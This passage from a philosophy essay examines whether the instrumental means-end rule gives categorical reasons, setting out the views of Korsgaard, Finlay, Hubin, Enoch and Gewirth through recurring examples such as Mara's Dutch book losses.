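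An agent can also act for reasons without thinking about means and ends. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a man who intends to respect a friend's privacy and therefore knocks before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to on this occasion, not a means of producing a state of affairs in which people respect her privacy. Sylvan argues that much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning has this structure, and that practical rationality can do without an instrumental rule. If Nell could reason this way, she would be open to some reasons even though she ignored M/E.

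Even if M/E is categorical, it requires much less than step 4. Ines followed it each time she paid the dean, because she wanted the next contract and believed paying would get it. Mara followed it when she chose a ticket worth at most $10 over a certain $11, because by her own figures the ticket would bring her more. Mara might violate M/E by staying in bed when she wants a better back, but M/E doesn't require anyone to have credences that add up to 1 or preferences without cycles.

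### Whether the rule needs worthy ends

Dreier tried to combine a rule that doesn't depend on desires with reasons that do. Christine Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian view, thinks this combination is unstable. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that nobody can be required to take the means to her ends unless other principles determine which ends she should adopt. The blog post *hypothetical imperatives* (2010) compares a theory that has only hypothetical imperatives to an irrigation system with no water in it. According to the post, "If you want X, do Y" means "Supposing that X is a worthy goal, you should do Y."

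If this is right, Mara's wants alone can't give her a reason to avoid losing $2. Her own good would have to be worth pursuing, and if it is, she has a categorical reason that doesn't depend on the Dutch book argument. But the five-step argument was supposed to start from what she wants, without assuming anything about what is worth wanting.

Hume's followers reply that wanting something can be enough to give a person a reason. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) considers the complaint that they explain how reasons pass from ends to means but never where the reasons come from. He thinks the complaint misunderstands the nature and purpose of their theory, and that the theory can avoid it without adding reasons that hold regardless of what people want.

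Korsgaard argues against stopping at instrumentalism, and *Practical Nihilism* describes her argument as a fight on two fronts. Instrumentalists stand between nihilists, who think there are no reasons to do anything, and Kantians, who accept categorical reasons. Korsgaard claims that any argument that takes us from nihilism to instrumentalism can also take us on to categorical reasons, and that whatever instrumentalists say against Kantians, nihilists can say against instrumentalists. For instance, if an instrumentalist asks Mara's friend why anyone should care about strangers, a nihilist can ask the instrumentalist why anyone should care about getting what they want.

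Many instrumentalists think their case is easier to make, since nearly everybody accepts that people should take the means to their ends, and only instrumentalism's opponents want to add to this. Thomas Schmidt has argued that instrumentalism doesn't win by default. One reason to agree with him is that the two sides already disagree about M/E, for instance about whether the madman who wants a nuclear war has a reason to start one. An instrumentalist who says that he does is making a controversial claim. But this doesn't help a defender of step 5, who still needs a positive argument that the reason is categorical.

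Korsgaard tries to supply one by asking what it is to will an end, as opposed to merely wanting it. She thinks that to will an end is to commit yourself to realising it, including taking the means. When Nell stays in her chair, she fails to live up to her own commitment, so the authority she ignores is her own. On this account, Nell must see catching the train as good in some way. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, recognises the appeal of this condition, because people don't seem to be really required to take the means to everything they happen to desire. But Korsgaard's explanation doesn't cover a man who sets out on a spiteful prank that he sees no good in, even though he can still plan it well or badly.

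Jean Hampton argued instead from the word "ought". If Mara ought to swim because she wants a better back, what she ought to do depends on a desire, but the "ought" is not itself a desire. Hampton thought it has the same objective authority as a moral "ought", an authority she admitted was "metaphysically occult". Anyone who rejects categorical imperatives because their authority is mysterious should therefore reject hypothetical ones too. But a sceptic can accept this argument and reject both kinds.

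### Finlay's denial that there is such a rule

In *Against All Reason*, Finlay accepts the challenge on Hume's behalf and denies that reason commands anyone to take the means to her ends. He holds that a genuine command of reason must be possible to disobey and so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it.

M/E in its simple form is open to challenge. It needs wide scope, so that someone who could get a job only by murdering a rival can give up the job instead. But that isn't enough. Suppose a woman values world peace but believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. She shouldn't do that, but she needn't stop valuing peace either. The rule must therefore be about what people intend, not about what they desire. Finlay arrives, after some further repairs, at roughly this:

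If you intend an end and believe that an action is necessary to achieve it, you ought either to intend the action or to stop intending the end.

This rule applies to every agent whatever her ends, and Finlay agrees that nobody could reasonably object to it. But he thinks this is because nobody can break it. Suppose a woman intends to see where the kitten is and believes that she has to turn on the light to do so. To intend to see the kitten is to be set on doing what it takes to see it. While she has that intention and belief, her efforts will be directed at turning on the light, and Finlay thinks that intending to turn it on is nothing more than this. So if she still believes she has to turn on the light but doesn't intend to, she no longer intends to see the kitten.

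The usual counterexamples are people like the smoker who has resolved to quit but lights another cigarette. Finlay thinks the smoker may believe that he can have one more and still quit. If he had resolved never to smoke again, he gives up that intention, at least for the moment, when he lights the cigarette, though he may still wish that he would quit. Broome describes a harder case, in which a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Finlay would have to say that the man has stopped intending to live, which is at least a natural thing to think of someone who behaves that way.

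People also have intentions that they aren't thinking about. A woman who intends to ring her sister tonight may forget to when she loses her temper with a neighbour, and it seems odd to say that she has changed her mind. Finlay suggests that her failure may be one of memory, and that perhaps she doesn't really have the intention while it is out of her mind. The second suggestion is harder to believe. But even if she does break the rule, she does it by forgetting, whereas the people in the standard examples know what they are doing.

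If Finlay is right, the rule resembles the orders of a king whom Hubin discusses, from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king boasts that even the sun obeys him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king checks an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight. Nobody disobeys this king, but he has no authority, because he commands only what would happen anyway.

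Hubin doubts that every norm must be one that people can violate. He imagines a volunteer in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments who believes that pressing a button will give an innocent person an electric shock, and who refuses because he thinks it wrong to hurt innocent people. This norm guides him even though the button isn't connected to anyone, so pressing it couldn't have hurt anybody. But the volunteer could have tried to violate the norm, whereas on Finlay's account nobody can knowingly even try to intend an end without intending what she believes necessary for it.

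Finlay still has to explain why it seems true that Mara ought to swim. He thinks every "ought" is relative to some end. Given her desire for a better back, she ought to swim because otherwise that desire will go unsatisfied, and he sees no need for a further command of reason to explain why this matters. In *Motivation to the Means* (2023), he similarly argues that desiring an end is enough to explain why people are motivated to take the means. Korsgaard and Thomas Nagel had thought this required a separate faculty of reason.

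On Finlay's view, every reason in the five-step argument depends on an end, so step 5 is false. If Dreier, Korsgaard or Hampton is right, the categorical part of the argument is the rule about means and ends that step 2 relies on. The size and frequency of the losses are irrelevant to this dispute. A defender can show that something is categorical by establishing that rule, without a Dutch book, and finding more Dutch books can't make up for failing to establish it.

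### Whether anyone can opt out of being an agent

Constructivists in ethics hold that truths about reasons follow from what anyone who acts is committed to. On one version, every agent must value what she needs to be an agent, because she couldn't pursue any end without it. Greta, like Mara, needs to be alive, free to act and able to carry out a plan. She can't coherently value incoherence while being indifferent to everything she needs to pursue it.

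Korsgaard similarly argues that people who never took the means to their ends would not be agents. If timidity, idleness or depression always diverted Mara from what she set out to do, she would be only a succession of impulses, with no self in charge of them. Korsgaard thinks the reason to follow the instrumental rule is that without it one doesn't exist as an agent.

But this threatens only people who break the rule very often. Finlay compares the rule to the advice to brush one's teeth, which one can reasonably ignore on many occasions. Mara has been akratic every Monday for months and is obviously still an agent, since she makes plans, places bets and argues with her friend. Ines is an agent too, despite her cyclic preferences. They already have whatever coherence agency requires, so the need to be agents gives them no reason to acquire more.

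David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose a constructivist convinces someone that only people with certain commitments count as agents. That person can reply that she doesn't care about being an agent and is happy to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent but without those commitments. Trying to checkmate one's opponent is part of playing chess, but a person has a reason to try for checkmate on that account only if she has a reason to play chess. The constructivist likewise has to show that there is a reason to be an agent.

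A constructivist can answer that agency is a game one can't decline to play, because someone who considers whether to be an agent and decides against it is acting like an agent in doing so. This seems true, but being unable to leave a game doesn't give one a reason to play it well. Finlay makes a similar point about Korsgaard's unified self, noting that Buddhists and existentialists have taught people to give up the idea of such a self. If Korsgaard appeals to a desire to go on existing as an agent, the reason depends on a desire after all. If she appeals to a further rule that commands people to go on existing, that rule will be less obvious than the rule about means that she wanted to explain.

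### From coherence to morality

Kant wanted a categorical imperative because he thought it would be the basis of morality. Suppose the five-step argument succeeds and Mara reforms. Her credences add up to 1, her preferences have no cycles, and she swims every Monday. One morning she sees a stranger drowning and walks on because she doesn't want to be late for breakfast. She wants only her own good, believes that helping would be a nuisance, and intends to go home. These attitudes are consistent with one another. Mara has become a coherent egoist, and she may be worse for other people than before because she is now better at getting what she wants.

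Gauthier's constrained maximisation might give her a reason to keep her agreements with people who can tell whether she is trustworthy. It wouldn't give her a reason to help the drowning man, who has made no agreement with her and may never be able to do anything for her.

Kant himself argued that people must act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. He thought that nobody could will a world in which people never help each other, because anyone might one day need help. Mara can agree that she wouldn't like such a world, but walking past one stranger won't bring it about. She might ask why it matters what would happen if everybody did the same, when they won't. Kant has to convince her that a principle is acceptable for her only if it is acceptable for everyone, and she can deny this without being incoherent in the sense of step 1.

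In 1978, Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the needs of agents. He argued that every agent must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods, because she can't act without them, and must therefore claim a right to them. Since she claims this right simply because she is an agent, she must accept that all other agents have it too.

Mara can accept that she needs her freedom and has every reason to defend it. She can also accept that the drowning man needs his life for the same reason, and has every reason to shout for help. It doesn't follow that *she* has a reason to help him. Two people who want the last seat on a train can each see that the other has a reason to sit down, without either having a reason to stand. To get from Mara's needs to the stranger's claim on her, Gewirth needs the premise that one person's reason to want something is also a reason for others not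 to stand in the way, or even to help. This premise may be true, but Mara's losses to the bookmaker don't support it, and she has denied it all along by caring only about herself.
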